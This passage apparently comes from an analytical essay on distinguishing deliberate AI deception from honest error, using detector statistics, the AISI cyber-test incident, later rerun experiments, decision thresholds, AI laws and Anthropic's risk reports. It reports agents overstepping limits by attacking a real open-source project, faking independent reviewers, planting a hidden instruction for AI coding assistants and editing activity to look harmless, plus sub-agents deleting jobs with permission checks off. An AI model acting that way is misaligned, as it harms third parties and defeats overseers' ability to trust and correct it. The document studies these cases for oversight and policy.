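Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their work partly to avoid these problems. They try to detect statements that a model believes to be false, rather than the intent to deceive. They count a model as believing something if its context clearly establishes it, if the model asserts it once the pressure to lie is gone, or if training required the model to learn it. Smith and colleagues had already found this approach promising, but pointed out that it still depends on knowing what the model believes. Hollinsworth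 and colleagues accept that their approach avoids many of the problems but not all.

One remaining problem is that nearly all the probes' training examples are labeled on the assumption that the model believes what its context shows. By that rule, the misreading agent's log entry counts as a lie, because the folder listing in its context shows that the program was live. The rule is reasonable for simple examples and a competent model, which has probably read the context correctly. But a probe trained this way might learn to detect any conflict between a statement and the context, and it would then flag honest misreadings as lies. Researchers would have to test it on a large set of honest misreadings to find out.

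Another partial answer is to check whether a reading moves in the right direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not know whether Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test, so they rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary requests. Across eleven tests, signs of suspicion in the NLA descriptions fell or stayed the same. This makes comparisons between conditions more credible, but it doesn't establish how to interpret an absolute figure. For example, a signal in 19% of places does not mean that the model was 19% sure it was being tested.

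Smith and colleagues argue that no one can yet test whether detectors trained on simple cases work on strategic deception, though they do not claim that the detectors will fail. A developer will want to know whether a detector works before halting a deployment because of its alarm.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose researchers solve the validation problem and produce a detector that catches 90% of deliberate attempts and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. A company uses it on a million events, of which one in 10,000 is an attempt. The detector catches 90 of the 100 attempts. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the other 999,900 events, so the share of alarms that are right is

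90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

Only about one alarm in 112 comes from a deliberate attempt. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe from *AgentDecept* would be right about once in 530 alarms.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 45% of the events that both flagged would be deliberate attempts. But two probes that both react to double negatives would raise many of their false alarms on the same events.

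The same detector is much more useful after something has gone wrong. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attempt by 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90. In the search through a million events, those odds start at 1 to 9,999. An evaluator who has found the shutdown program deleted and thinks an attempt and an error are equally likely starts at 1 to 1. An alarm would then raise the probability of an attempt to about 99%.

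This holds only if the 1% false-alarm rate applies to accidental deletions as well as to routine work. It may not, because an agent that notices its own mistake may produce some of the same signals as one that is lying, as Opus 4.6 did when its answer differed from the calculator's. If the detector raised a false alarm on 20% of accidental errors, the probability of an attempt would be only 82%. The sandbagging game comes closest to measuring this rate, because its honest models also gave wrong answers, but three honest models are far too few to estimate it.

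## Acting when the evidence does not settle the question

Even when an alarm from a good detector means an 82% chance of a deliberate attempt, someone still has to decide what happens to the model, and most evaluators have much weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to act within an hour. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an AI agent was trying to get malicious code into a real software project, and AISI stopped all the related tests. When AISI published its findings a week later, it still could not tell whether the agent had understood that its targets were real people.

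### What the agents did

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve a hidden flag from simulated networks. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave them internet access and switched off their developers' filters against hacking. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

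The most serious sequence began after Mythos 5 failed to get in by permitted routes. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the model noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It searched GitHub for a project the machine might be downloading software from, chose one whose developers had no connection to the test, and submitted a malicious change to that project's code.

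The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's timeline of the attack, which lasted about 34 hours. The agent emailed both project maintainers under invented names and filed a bug report with a hidden instruction telling AI coding assistants to run its script. When someone warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to vouch for the code. It planned to delay that account's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

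A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the incident came fairly close to causing some. A suspicious outsider ran the malicious code, and the agent briefly gained access to that person's machine, but the outsider was using an isolated environment as a precaution.

### Evidence of intent and faults in the test

Anthropic found no concealment in its own four incidents, but there was plenty in the UK cyber test. An agent that disguises code and fakes an independent review knows that the reviewer would object, but it may still think the reviewer is fictional, because a hacking exercise can include made-up staff whom the player is supposed to trick. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but apparently concluded that the developers were part of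 the scenario. Those beliefs are compatible, since a test designer could have planted a fictional developer on the real site.

The test also had serious faults. In some runs, the instructions wrongly prohibited the intended solution, so an agent that believed them had no permitted way to finish. Nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists this as a contributing factor. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets.

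These faults explain why an agent looked for a way out of the simulated network better than they explain the fake reviewer. AISI also found that in some runs agents behaved this way even though they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise as intended, and concluded that the task's difficulty did not fully account for their behavior.

AISI nevertheless declined to judge the agent's state of mind. It called the evidence so far mixed and wrote that it could not yet be certain "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. Depending on what the agent understood and believed, the attack on the project could have been an honest mistake about who the maintainers were, a reckless action or a deliberate attempt.

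### Why 10 in 122 is not a failure rate

The overall rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) is an average over very different models, so it isn't a general rate at which AI agents attack strangers. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models took none in 44. If AISI had given Mythos 5 fewer runs and the other models more, the overall rate would have been lower, even though no model would have been safer.

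The runs were also not independent. AISI writes that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came primarily from one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. That activity presumably extended over several runs, since the model's 17 actions were spread over nine runs, with at most nine in any one. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these, which put them in a different situation from an agent that starts without a working account or a half-finished attack.

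If all ten runs could be traced to a single decision to attack, the rate would be 1 in 122, or 0.8%. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02% to 4.5%. Counting actions instead gives 19 actions in 122 runs, or about 16 per hundred runs. The same records can therefore give rates that differ by a factor of 19, depending on what an evaluator counts as one failure.

None of these figures would apply to ordinary use, where models run with their filters on and most tasks are possible. They also matter little under a zero-tolerance standard.

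### What later experiments found

AISI published a much longer analysis in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the main run just before the agent submitted its malicious code. By then the software had condensed the run's history into a summary. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the results of its commands.

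After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued to attack or prepare an attack in all 25 reruns. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three of 25.

These results are evidence that the attack was not an honest mistake. Correcting the facts changed what the model said about the attack but not whether it attacked, while an order usually stopped it. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, telling the model explicitly once that the internet was real kept it from uploading its package by the original route.

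When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human programmers keep such files. Some of its arguments were circular, for example that the exercise had to be solvable, so the designers must have intended this attack. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They see this as a sign of biased reasoning, which Anthropic calls "motivated reasoning", and think the motive was probably to finish the task. The pattern suggests bias, but bad arguments that the maintainer was real would have been easier to miss, because that conclusion was true.

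The difference between the model's answers and its actions can also be read more mildly. A direct question makes a model consider something it might never have considered during the attack. Explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs in which models attacked, depending on the model. The wording of the question mattered too. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked when they said that a real person would be harmed, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the discrepancy was clear in just three of them. An agent that could have worked out the harm but never tried to is closer to acting recklessly than knowingly.

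To see whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which began after several failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of 500 runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, two older models in 7% to 8%, and the other four in 1% or less. The low scores are hard to interpret because the newer Claude models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's score may instead be too high, since in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

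Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. OpenAI has found signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work is real. They also acknowledge that most of their evidence is what models wrote, which nobody knows how to verify. After three months of work, honest error looks less likely than it did in August, but the evidence does not yet settle whether the cause was recklessness or a deliberate attempt. METR is to review the transcripts independently.

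### How likely an attempt has to be

An evaluator who has to act before such an investigation is finished needs to estimate how likely it is that the event was a deliberate attempt and judge how bad each kind of wrong decision would be. The numbers below are illustrative.

If the evaluator starts with a 5% chance that a harmful event was a deliberate attempt, the odds are 1 to 19. For each finding, the evaluator multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that finding is if the event was an attempt than if it was an error.

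The evaluator learns that the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and judges this four times as likely if the activity was a deliberate attempt as if it was an accidental error. The odds of an attempt become 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. A second, independent finding is three times as likely if there was an attempt, which raises the odds to 12 to 19 and the probability to 12/31, or about 39%.

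That last step would be wrong if both findings rested on the same reasoning trace. If the trace doesn't reflect what drove the agent, two incriminating remarks in it are unreliable for the same reason. The evaluator should ask how much more likely the second remark is under an attempt than under an accident, given the first. If the second remark only repeats the first, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 17%. If it is 1.5 times more likely under an attempt, the probability rises to 24%. In AISI's case, GitHub's records could confirm the fake accounts independently of the trace, but the agent's remark that GitHub was real appears only in the trace.

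Now suppose that missing an attempt costs *R* times as much as a false alarm, meaning an error that the evaluator treats as an attempt. If *p* is the probability of an attempt, acting on the worse reading is justified when

*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × 1, or *p* > 1/(1 + *R*).

With *R* at 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The table shows how the decision changes with the cost ratio.

| Cost of a missed attempt, relative to a false alarm | Threshold | Act at 5%? | Act at 17%? | Act at 39%? |
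|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No | No | No |
| 2 | 33% | No | No | Yes |
| 10 | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At a ratio of 50, the evaluator should act at the starting probability of 5%, before looking at any evidence. After that, only signs of an error can change the decision. To bring 5% below the threshold, a finding would have to be about 2.6 times more likely under an error than under an attempt. After both incriminating findings, it would have to be about 32 times more likely. A clean rerun experiment might provide evidence that strong, for instance if the misreading agent at the chemical plant always stopped once somebody labelled the live folder.

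Whoever chooses the ratio can determine the answer. If a missed attempt could lead to mass casualties, it is easy to argue for a ratio in the thousands, and then almost any odd event counts as an attempt. A company that wants to keep its model in service can just as easily argue for a ratio of 2. The best protection is to fix the ratio before anything goes wrong, when nobody knows which answer it will give.

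The ratio also depends on the response. Pausing a test for a week does little harm if the event turns out to be an error, while withdrawing a model from all its users does a lot. If the harm is scored at 50 for a missed attempt, 1 for a needless pause and 25 for a needless withdrawal, then a pause is justified when the probability of an attempt is above 2%, and a withdrawal only when it is above 33%. The evaluator would pause at 17% and withdraw at 39%. The calculation allows only for attempts and errors, so the evaluator must also decide how to classify recklessness. For actions that could be catastrophic, it seems safer to count recklessness with attempts, because a reckless agent is likely to take the same risk again.

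### Four policies

An institution that doesn't want to do this calculation for every incident can adopt a standing policy. It might presume an attempt, presume an error, judge by severity alone, or restrict the system's use until it knows more.

Take the evaluator with one incriminating finding, at 17.4%, and suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a missed attempt 50. Presuming an attempt has an expected cost of 0.826 × 1 = 0.83, and presuming an error costs 0.174 × 50 = 8.7. Suppose a temporary restriction costs 0.2 whatever the truth is, prevents harm while it lasts, and gives time for an investigation that classifies 95% of attempts and 95% of errors correctly. The expected cost is then

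0.2 + (0.826 × 0.05 × 1) + (0.174 × 0.05 × 50) = 0.68,

which is the lowest of the three. But if the investigation is right only 90% of the time, following its verdict costs 1.15, which is worse than presuming an attempt from the start. Even after such an investigation reports an error, the probability of an attempt is still about 2.3%, which is above the threshold. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the investigation can be good enough to change the decision, and the record of the sandbagging game, in which investigators identified one or two models out of five, is not encouraging.

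Presuming an error makes sense when mistakes are common and do little harm, as it did for Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who wanted to track a trend. Presuming an attempt is better for rare and terrible actions, but it has a drawback that the calculation leaves out. AISI and Anthropic both searched their own records and published what they found. If regulators treated every disclosed incident as a deliberate attack, developers would have less reason to search. The presumption can also lead to the wrong repair, such as retraining a model when renaming a folder would fix the problem.

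Judging an event by severity alone avoids the question of motive. Severity has to include the harm that could have happened, because nobody was hurt in the AISI case. AISI assessed each event for its potential to cause harm, and noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the agent from succeeding.

Ayres and Balkin's legal argument for objective standards supports a version of this policy. In one of their examples, defamation, a US public figure who sues must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is difficult to establish for a chatbot. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the company took reasonable precautions against the risk.

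On that approach, a court would not need to know what Mythos 5 believed about the maintainers, because a competent human security tester would not plant malware in a stranger's project on the chance that the stranger was fictional. The court could also ask whether AISI was reasonable to give the agent internet access without telling it what was forbidden or monitoring the runs in real time. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in the summer's incidents was the lack of monitoring, and that people have to take responsibility for the agents they create and assign.

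A great advantage of an objective standard is that a court can apply it now, without knowing how to read a model's beliefs. It works best where money can compensate for the harm and the threat of paying damages makes companies careful. But damages cannot repair mass casualties, so a standard for catastrophic actions must also try to predict which systems are likely to commit them, and motive still matters for that prediction.

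### What Anthropic did before it had a verdict

Anthropic chose restriction. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared on August 31, before the company had finished analysing the Claude incidents. Anthropic already suspected biased reasoning and recklessness, but it had not determined how far the models realised they were on the real internet, or whether they knowingly disregarded the signs.

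By then Anthropic had paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It restarted the tests after adding a classifier that checks for attempts to escape from a test and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and kept some closed until someone could review them by hand.

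Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should check this before each one. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, state which systems are in scope, and use a monitor that stops any run that goes outside those systems. Anthropic wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". Such claims can turn out to be false, as they did in all four Claude incidents.

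Most of these measures are useful whether the behavior was accidental or deliberate. A sealed network stops an agent even if it isn't confused about its target. Clear limits and solvable tasks mainly prevent errors, while a pause in training matters more if the models have learned to pursue tasks regardless of the consequences. Anthropic could therefore justify nearly all of the measures without knowing what its models had believed. AISI (2026) later adopted the same principle for its own tests, writing that the environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

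The restrictions were fairly narrow. They covered testing and training, and the new rules for testers did not apply to customers using models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic ended most of the pauses because it had improved its controls, not because it had cleared the models. That is reasonable if the controls work. A company that relies on them should be able to show that they would stop an agent trying to get around them, since it has not ruled out that possibility.

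### Over-reading and excusing

A year before the incident, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at AISI itself, warned against reading too much intent into AI systems. It compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. In one famous case, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Some people took this as a new name for the swan, but she may have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied videotapes of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that much of his signing imitated or responded to his teachers' prompts.

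Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often without control conditions or a clear theory of what scheming is, and describe the results in words that imply human motives. They want the research to continue, but to a higher standard.

The AISI incident, as it stood in August, was open to this criticism because it was mostly one episode, it took place in a faulty test, and the most quotable evidence came from a few lines of reasoning. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". She added that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident.

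The October experiments address part of the criticism. Järviniemi and colleagues changed one set of facts at a time, compared several models, and saw similar attacks across many scenarios, so the evidence for the behaviour is no longer just an anecdote. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming, argues that its appearance at several companies suggests the problem is stubborn, because they have enormous financial reasons to fix it. But these findings don't establish the motive, because a tendency to misread impossible exercises could also be stubborn and appear at several companies.

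The opposite mistake is to dismiss every deliberate attempt as a glitch. Nearly every incident of 2026 involved some fault or gap in the test, because a model in a perfectly sealed and monitored test would not have reached anyone. A faulty test is therefore about as likely whether the model made a mistake or acted deliberately, so finding a fault should barely change the odds that the model acted deliberately. A particular fault can still matter. An instruction that wrongly forbids the intended solution makes a well-meaning agent more likely to look elsewhere, but it does little to explain a fake reviewer. Anthropic's July account of its incidents, which the company later revised, relied heavily on faults in the test to explain them.

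Someone who shares Summerfield and colleagues' concerns could reply that if evaluators announce several deliberate attacks that turn out to be mistakes, people will pay less attention to the next warning. The decision rule can account for this by treating each false alarm as more harmful. If that harm is five times as large, the ratio falls from 50 to 10 and the threshold rises from 2% to 9%. But the harm comes mainly from the announcement, and an evaluator can restrict a model without claiming that it acted deliberately. The evaluator need only report that the agent edited its earlier activity after someone identified the malware.

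Scientific caution is therefore easier to combine with protective action than it seems from the argument. A sceptic might judge the edited activity to be only 1.5 times as likely under a deliberate attempt as under an accidental error, instead of four times. The probability of an attempt would then be about 7%, which is far too low to publish a finding of scheming. But if missing an attempt is 50 times as bad as restricting the model unnecessarily, 7% is still more than three times the level at which the sceptic should agree to keep the model off the internet.

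## Writing the distinction into laws and company frameworks

An evaluator can restrict one model without deciding what it was trying to do. Lawmakers and companies have to write their rules before they know the cases, and the wording determines whether anyone must establish what an AI system intended. An event that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 is a good test of such rules because it left no record of what the agent was trying to do.

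*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog rud.is, describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was neither logging that employee's use of AI nor monitoring the sub-agents, and it learned of the problem only because of the deletion. It believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but it has no record that could confirm this.

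Nobody was hurt, so most rules about catastrophes would not apply. But suppose another unmonitored agent deletes the shutdown program at the chemical plant, and the reactor explodes, killing 60 people. Either the misreading agent or the purposeful one could have made this *unrecorded deletion*.

### California's list of crimes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The Act sets no failure rate. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The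 incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

By naming crimes, the Act brings in a mental element. Murder in California requires malice, which covers both an intention to kill and a conscious disregard for human life. The purposeful agent has clear notes on what the shutdown program protects, so a human who did the same could well be guilty of murder. A reckless agent might also qualify if it was aware of the danger to life, but the misreading agent would not. The Act does not list involuntary manslaughter, which covers killing through criminal negligence. It lists cyberattacks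 without comparing them to a human crime or defining the word, so a model that attacked a real company while believing the company was simulated might still be covered.

An accident that killed 60 people could therefore fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. The developer might still have to report it, because critical safety incidents include a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The Act does not define loss of control either. A cautious developer would report the unrecorded deletion as a loss of control, but a less cautious one could argue that an agent that misread a file path was never out of control.

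One kind of critical safety incident requires no injury. A developer must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A single occurrence is enough, which makes this close to a zero-tolerance rule for reporting deliberate attempts.

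The incidents of 2026 show how narrow this is. The fake reviewer that Mythos 5 created in the UK test was meant to fool outside programmers, not Anthropic. The OpenAI agents that disguised commands in their own transcripts came closer to targeting their developer, since those were OpenAI's records. Anthropic's four incidents hurt nobody and involved no concealment that the company could find, so SB 53 seems not to have required a report, even though Claude broke into real companies' systems. The office of Rep. Casar of Texas has published a follow-up letter that presses Anthropic on what it disclosed to government bodies and affected parties.

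### New York, Europe and a draft federal law

New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a more explicit mental element. That version covered autonomous conduct that would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human did it. It was broader than California's list because it included gross negligence and any crime in New York's penal law with one of those mental elements. It would still have excluded an ordinary slip, and someone would have had to decide how careless the agent was.

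Lawmakers later amended the Act so that most of it follows California's law. The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The shorter deadline makes it harder to determine the agent's state of mind in time. Even with its models' transcripts, Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its account of what they had believed.

The European Union separates the two questions better. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible sources. The tendencies that companies must consider also include hallucination and a lack of reliability, so the Code covers accidental errors too.

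The AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads, directly or indirectly, to harms such as a death. Under the Code, the severity of the harm determines the deadline for a first report, which is ten days for a death. The company would therefore have to report the unrecorded deletion whatever the agent intended. The agent's reasons would matter afterwards, in the root cause analysis that the company must also provide.

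The Code requires companies to define their own measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and to explain which levels they accept. It does not set a common failure rate. A company could choose a rate for accidental errors and a different test for deliberate attempts, but it is not required to.

In the US Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). "Unintended" most naturally means that the developer did not intend the action, so the developer would be liable for the unrecorded deletion whichever agent was responsible, much as Ayres and Balkin recommend. The final text should specify whose intention matters, because if the word referred to the model's intentions, the developer would be liable for the misreading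 agent's mistake but not for the purposeful agent's choice, which would be absurd. Liability applies only after somebody has suffered harm, so it cannot replace a standard for deciding which systems to deploy.

### Anthropic's argument from goals

Anthropic has published the most detailed attempt by a company to assess the risk from its own models' deliberate actions. The work began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) studied sabotage because, unlike hallucination, it poses new risks that can be hard to respond to without preparation. They called it a risk report to make clear that they were not claiming to have met a risk level set in advance.

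Anthropic later committed to writing a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that this judgement was more subjective than the company liked.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, argues mainly from the absence of *coherent misaligned goals*. A model with such goals would pursue them consistently across a wide range of ordinary uses. It might, for example, routinely check whether an important task gave it a chance to disable its monitoring. The argument has three steps:

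1. Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce such goals. People had used the similar Opus 4.5 widely without seeing warning signs, and the training tasks were too narrow to reward seeking power. When Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave, they tended to do so inconsistently or to confess easily.
2. Tests, monitoring and interpretability work found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
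3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that kind of assessment.

Anthropic does not consider any one step sufficient, but it thinks that together they make such goals very unlikely. It also argues that Opus 4.6 is poor at hidden reasoning and complicated long-term plans, so monitoring and security would probably stop what the other steps missed. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

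The argument contains no failure rate because measured rates would mean little if a model were systematically resisting its testers. Ruling out coherent misaligned goals makes such resistance much less likely, so testers can trust their observations more.

But this leaves *context-dependent misalignment*, in which a model adopts a dangerous goal in a narrow set of situations and does nothing elsewhere to advance or hide it. The purposeful agent at the chemical plant is an example, since it turns against the shutdown program only when a shutdown threatens the day's output. Anthropic acknowledges that its case against this kind of misalignment is weaker, because that case depends on which situations the testers tried.

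The first step now looks weaker than it did in February. Anthropic had supported it by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how much it encouraged power-seeking or trying to change the wider world. No environment that Claude managed to score got more than 18. But in its August account of the changes it made after the cyber incidents, Anthropic reported that during a freeze in April it had flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems such as rewarding cheating or setting broken tasks. These faults do not directly teach a model to seek power, but they could teach it to finish a task by any means, which is closer to what happened in the cyber incidents and to what the purposeful agent does.

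### What METR objected to

METR reviewed both the pilot report and the report on Opus 4.6. It agreed with the overall rating in each but had reservations about some of the arguments. The main disagreement in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was over "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which is simple enough for a model to do without writing it down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model may not need complex reasoning to favour a bad goal or to suspect that it is in a test. METR thought such hidden reasoning was unlikely in Opus 4 and would not create a significant risk of sabotage at that model's level of ability.

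METR worried that Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there could be more. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

A clean record is reasonable evidence against misbehaviour that appears often, but weak evidence against a model that waits for a rare opportunity. Anthropic's report says a model might do nothing noticeable for months because it could not risk getting caught, but calls this very unlikely without earlier failures that would give a warning.

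METR does not always agree with Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk in that area.

### Where honest mistakes went

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first to cover all its models, still included accidental errors in its description of the threat. It listed three reasons an AI system might cause a catastrophe: it might persistently pursue dangerous goals, pursue them occasionally, or make "more innocent mistakes" when the stakes were high. The argument about coherent goals addresses only the first of these, so it does not cover an agent that has no bad goals but misreads a file path.

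By April the company had narrowed the description. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, excludes "honest mistakes" but covers misaligned actions that raise the risk of harm as a side effect, which include much of what the earlier sections called recklessness. Anthropic separately estimated how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

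Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a third boundary. It covers systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage if something directed them towards it, "either deliberately or inadvertently". "Inadvertently" describes how the system came to be directed at sabotage, so the policy covers a goal that training instilled by accident but does not clearly cover an accidental error by the system. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not commit sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The policy does not adopt SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which Anthropic handles in a separate document, so the same event could count under one document and not the other.

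The August report went furthest in defining its terms. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes its definition of misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. It can be misaligned without anyone having observed it. The definition usefully counts biased reasoning as misaligned even if nobody can determine whether the model acted recklessly or knowingly. But it excludes honest mistakes, and in the case of the deleted jobs there is no computation left to examine.

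Mowshowitz reports an objection from Nate Soares, who argues that AI is likely to cause human extinction. An AI system could carelessly start sub-agents that turn out to be misaligned, and the definition would not cover the original mistake even though it led to the harm. The deleted jobs show how easily this first step can happen. The main agent started unmonitored sub-agents because of instructions that somebody had forgotten to update.

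### From "very low" to "low"

The August report breaks the risk into three kinds of misalignment and, for each, multiplies

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

An online explainer, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, lays out how Anthropic rated these factors:

| Misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
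|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in narrow situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

Most of these ratings depend on the claim that the models are not very capable of secretly undermining oversight. If that is wrong, several factors rise together. For the second row, Mowshowitz argues that misalignment that exists across many situations and remains unknown must have escaped detection, so safeguards that rely on detection would probably fail too. He also doubts that misalignment in narrow situations is milder, because it could occur only when the model is confident that nobody is testing it.

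On these arguments, Anthropic would have kept its rating at "very low", but it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to rud.is, the main one was the UK test, whose transcripts Anthropic had not yet reviewed. The company added that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also notes.

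Raising the rating before reading the transcripts was the right response to an unresolved case, but it is harder to tell what effect this had. As Mowshowitz points out, neither "low" nor "very low" has a strict definition, so an outsider cannot tell how much evidence would change the rating again or what Anthropic would then have to do.

### Numerical limits and capability thresholds

xAI took nearly the opposite approach in its risk management framework of August 2025. To address the danger of losing control of a model, it set a limit on lying: the model had to be dishonest in fewer than one in two cases on MASK, Ren and colleagues' test of lying under pressure. A model that lied in 499 of 1,000 cases would have passed.

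Outsiders can at least check whether a model meets this limit, which they can't do with Anthropic's ratings. But the limit is a rate of deliberate acts, and rates measured in tests are least likely to hold in use when the acts are deliberate. The limit doesn't restrict accidental errors, because MASK doesn't count a sincere false statement as a lie. MASK also averages over questions with little at stake, so a model could score well while lying about something important.

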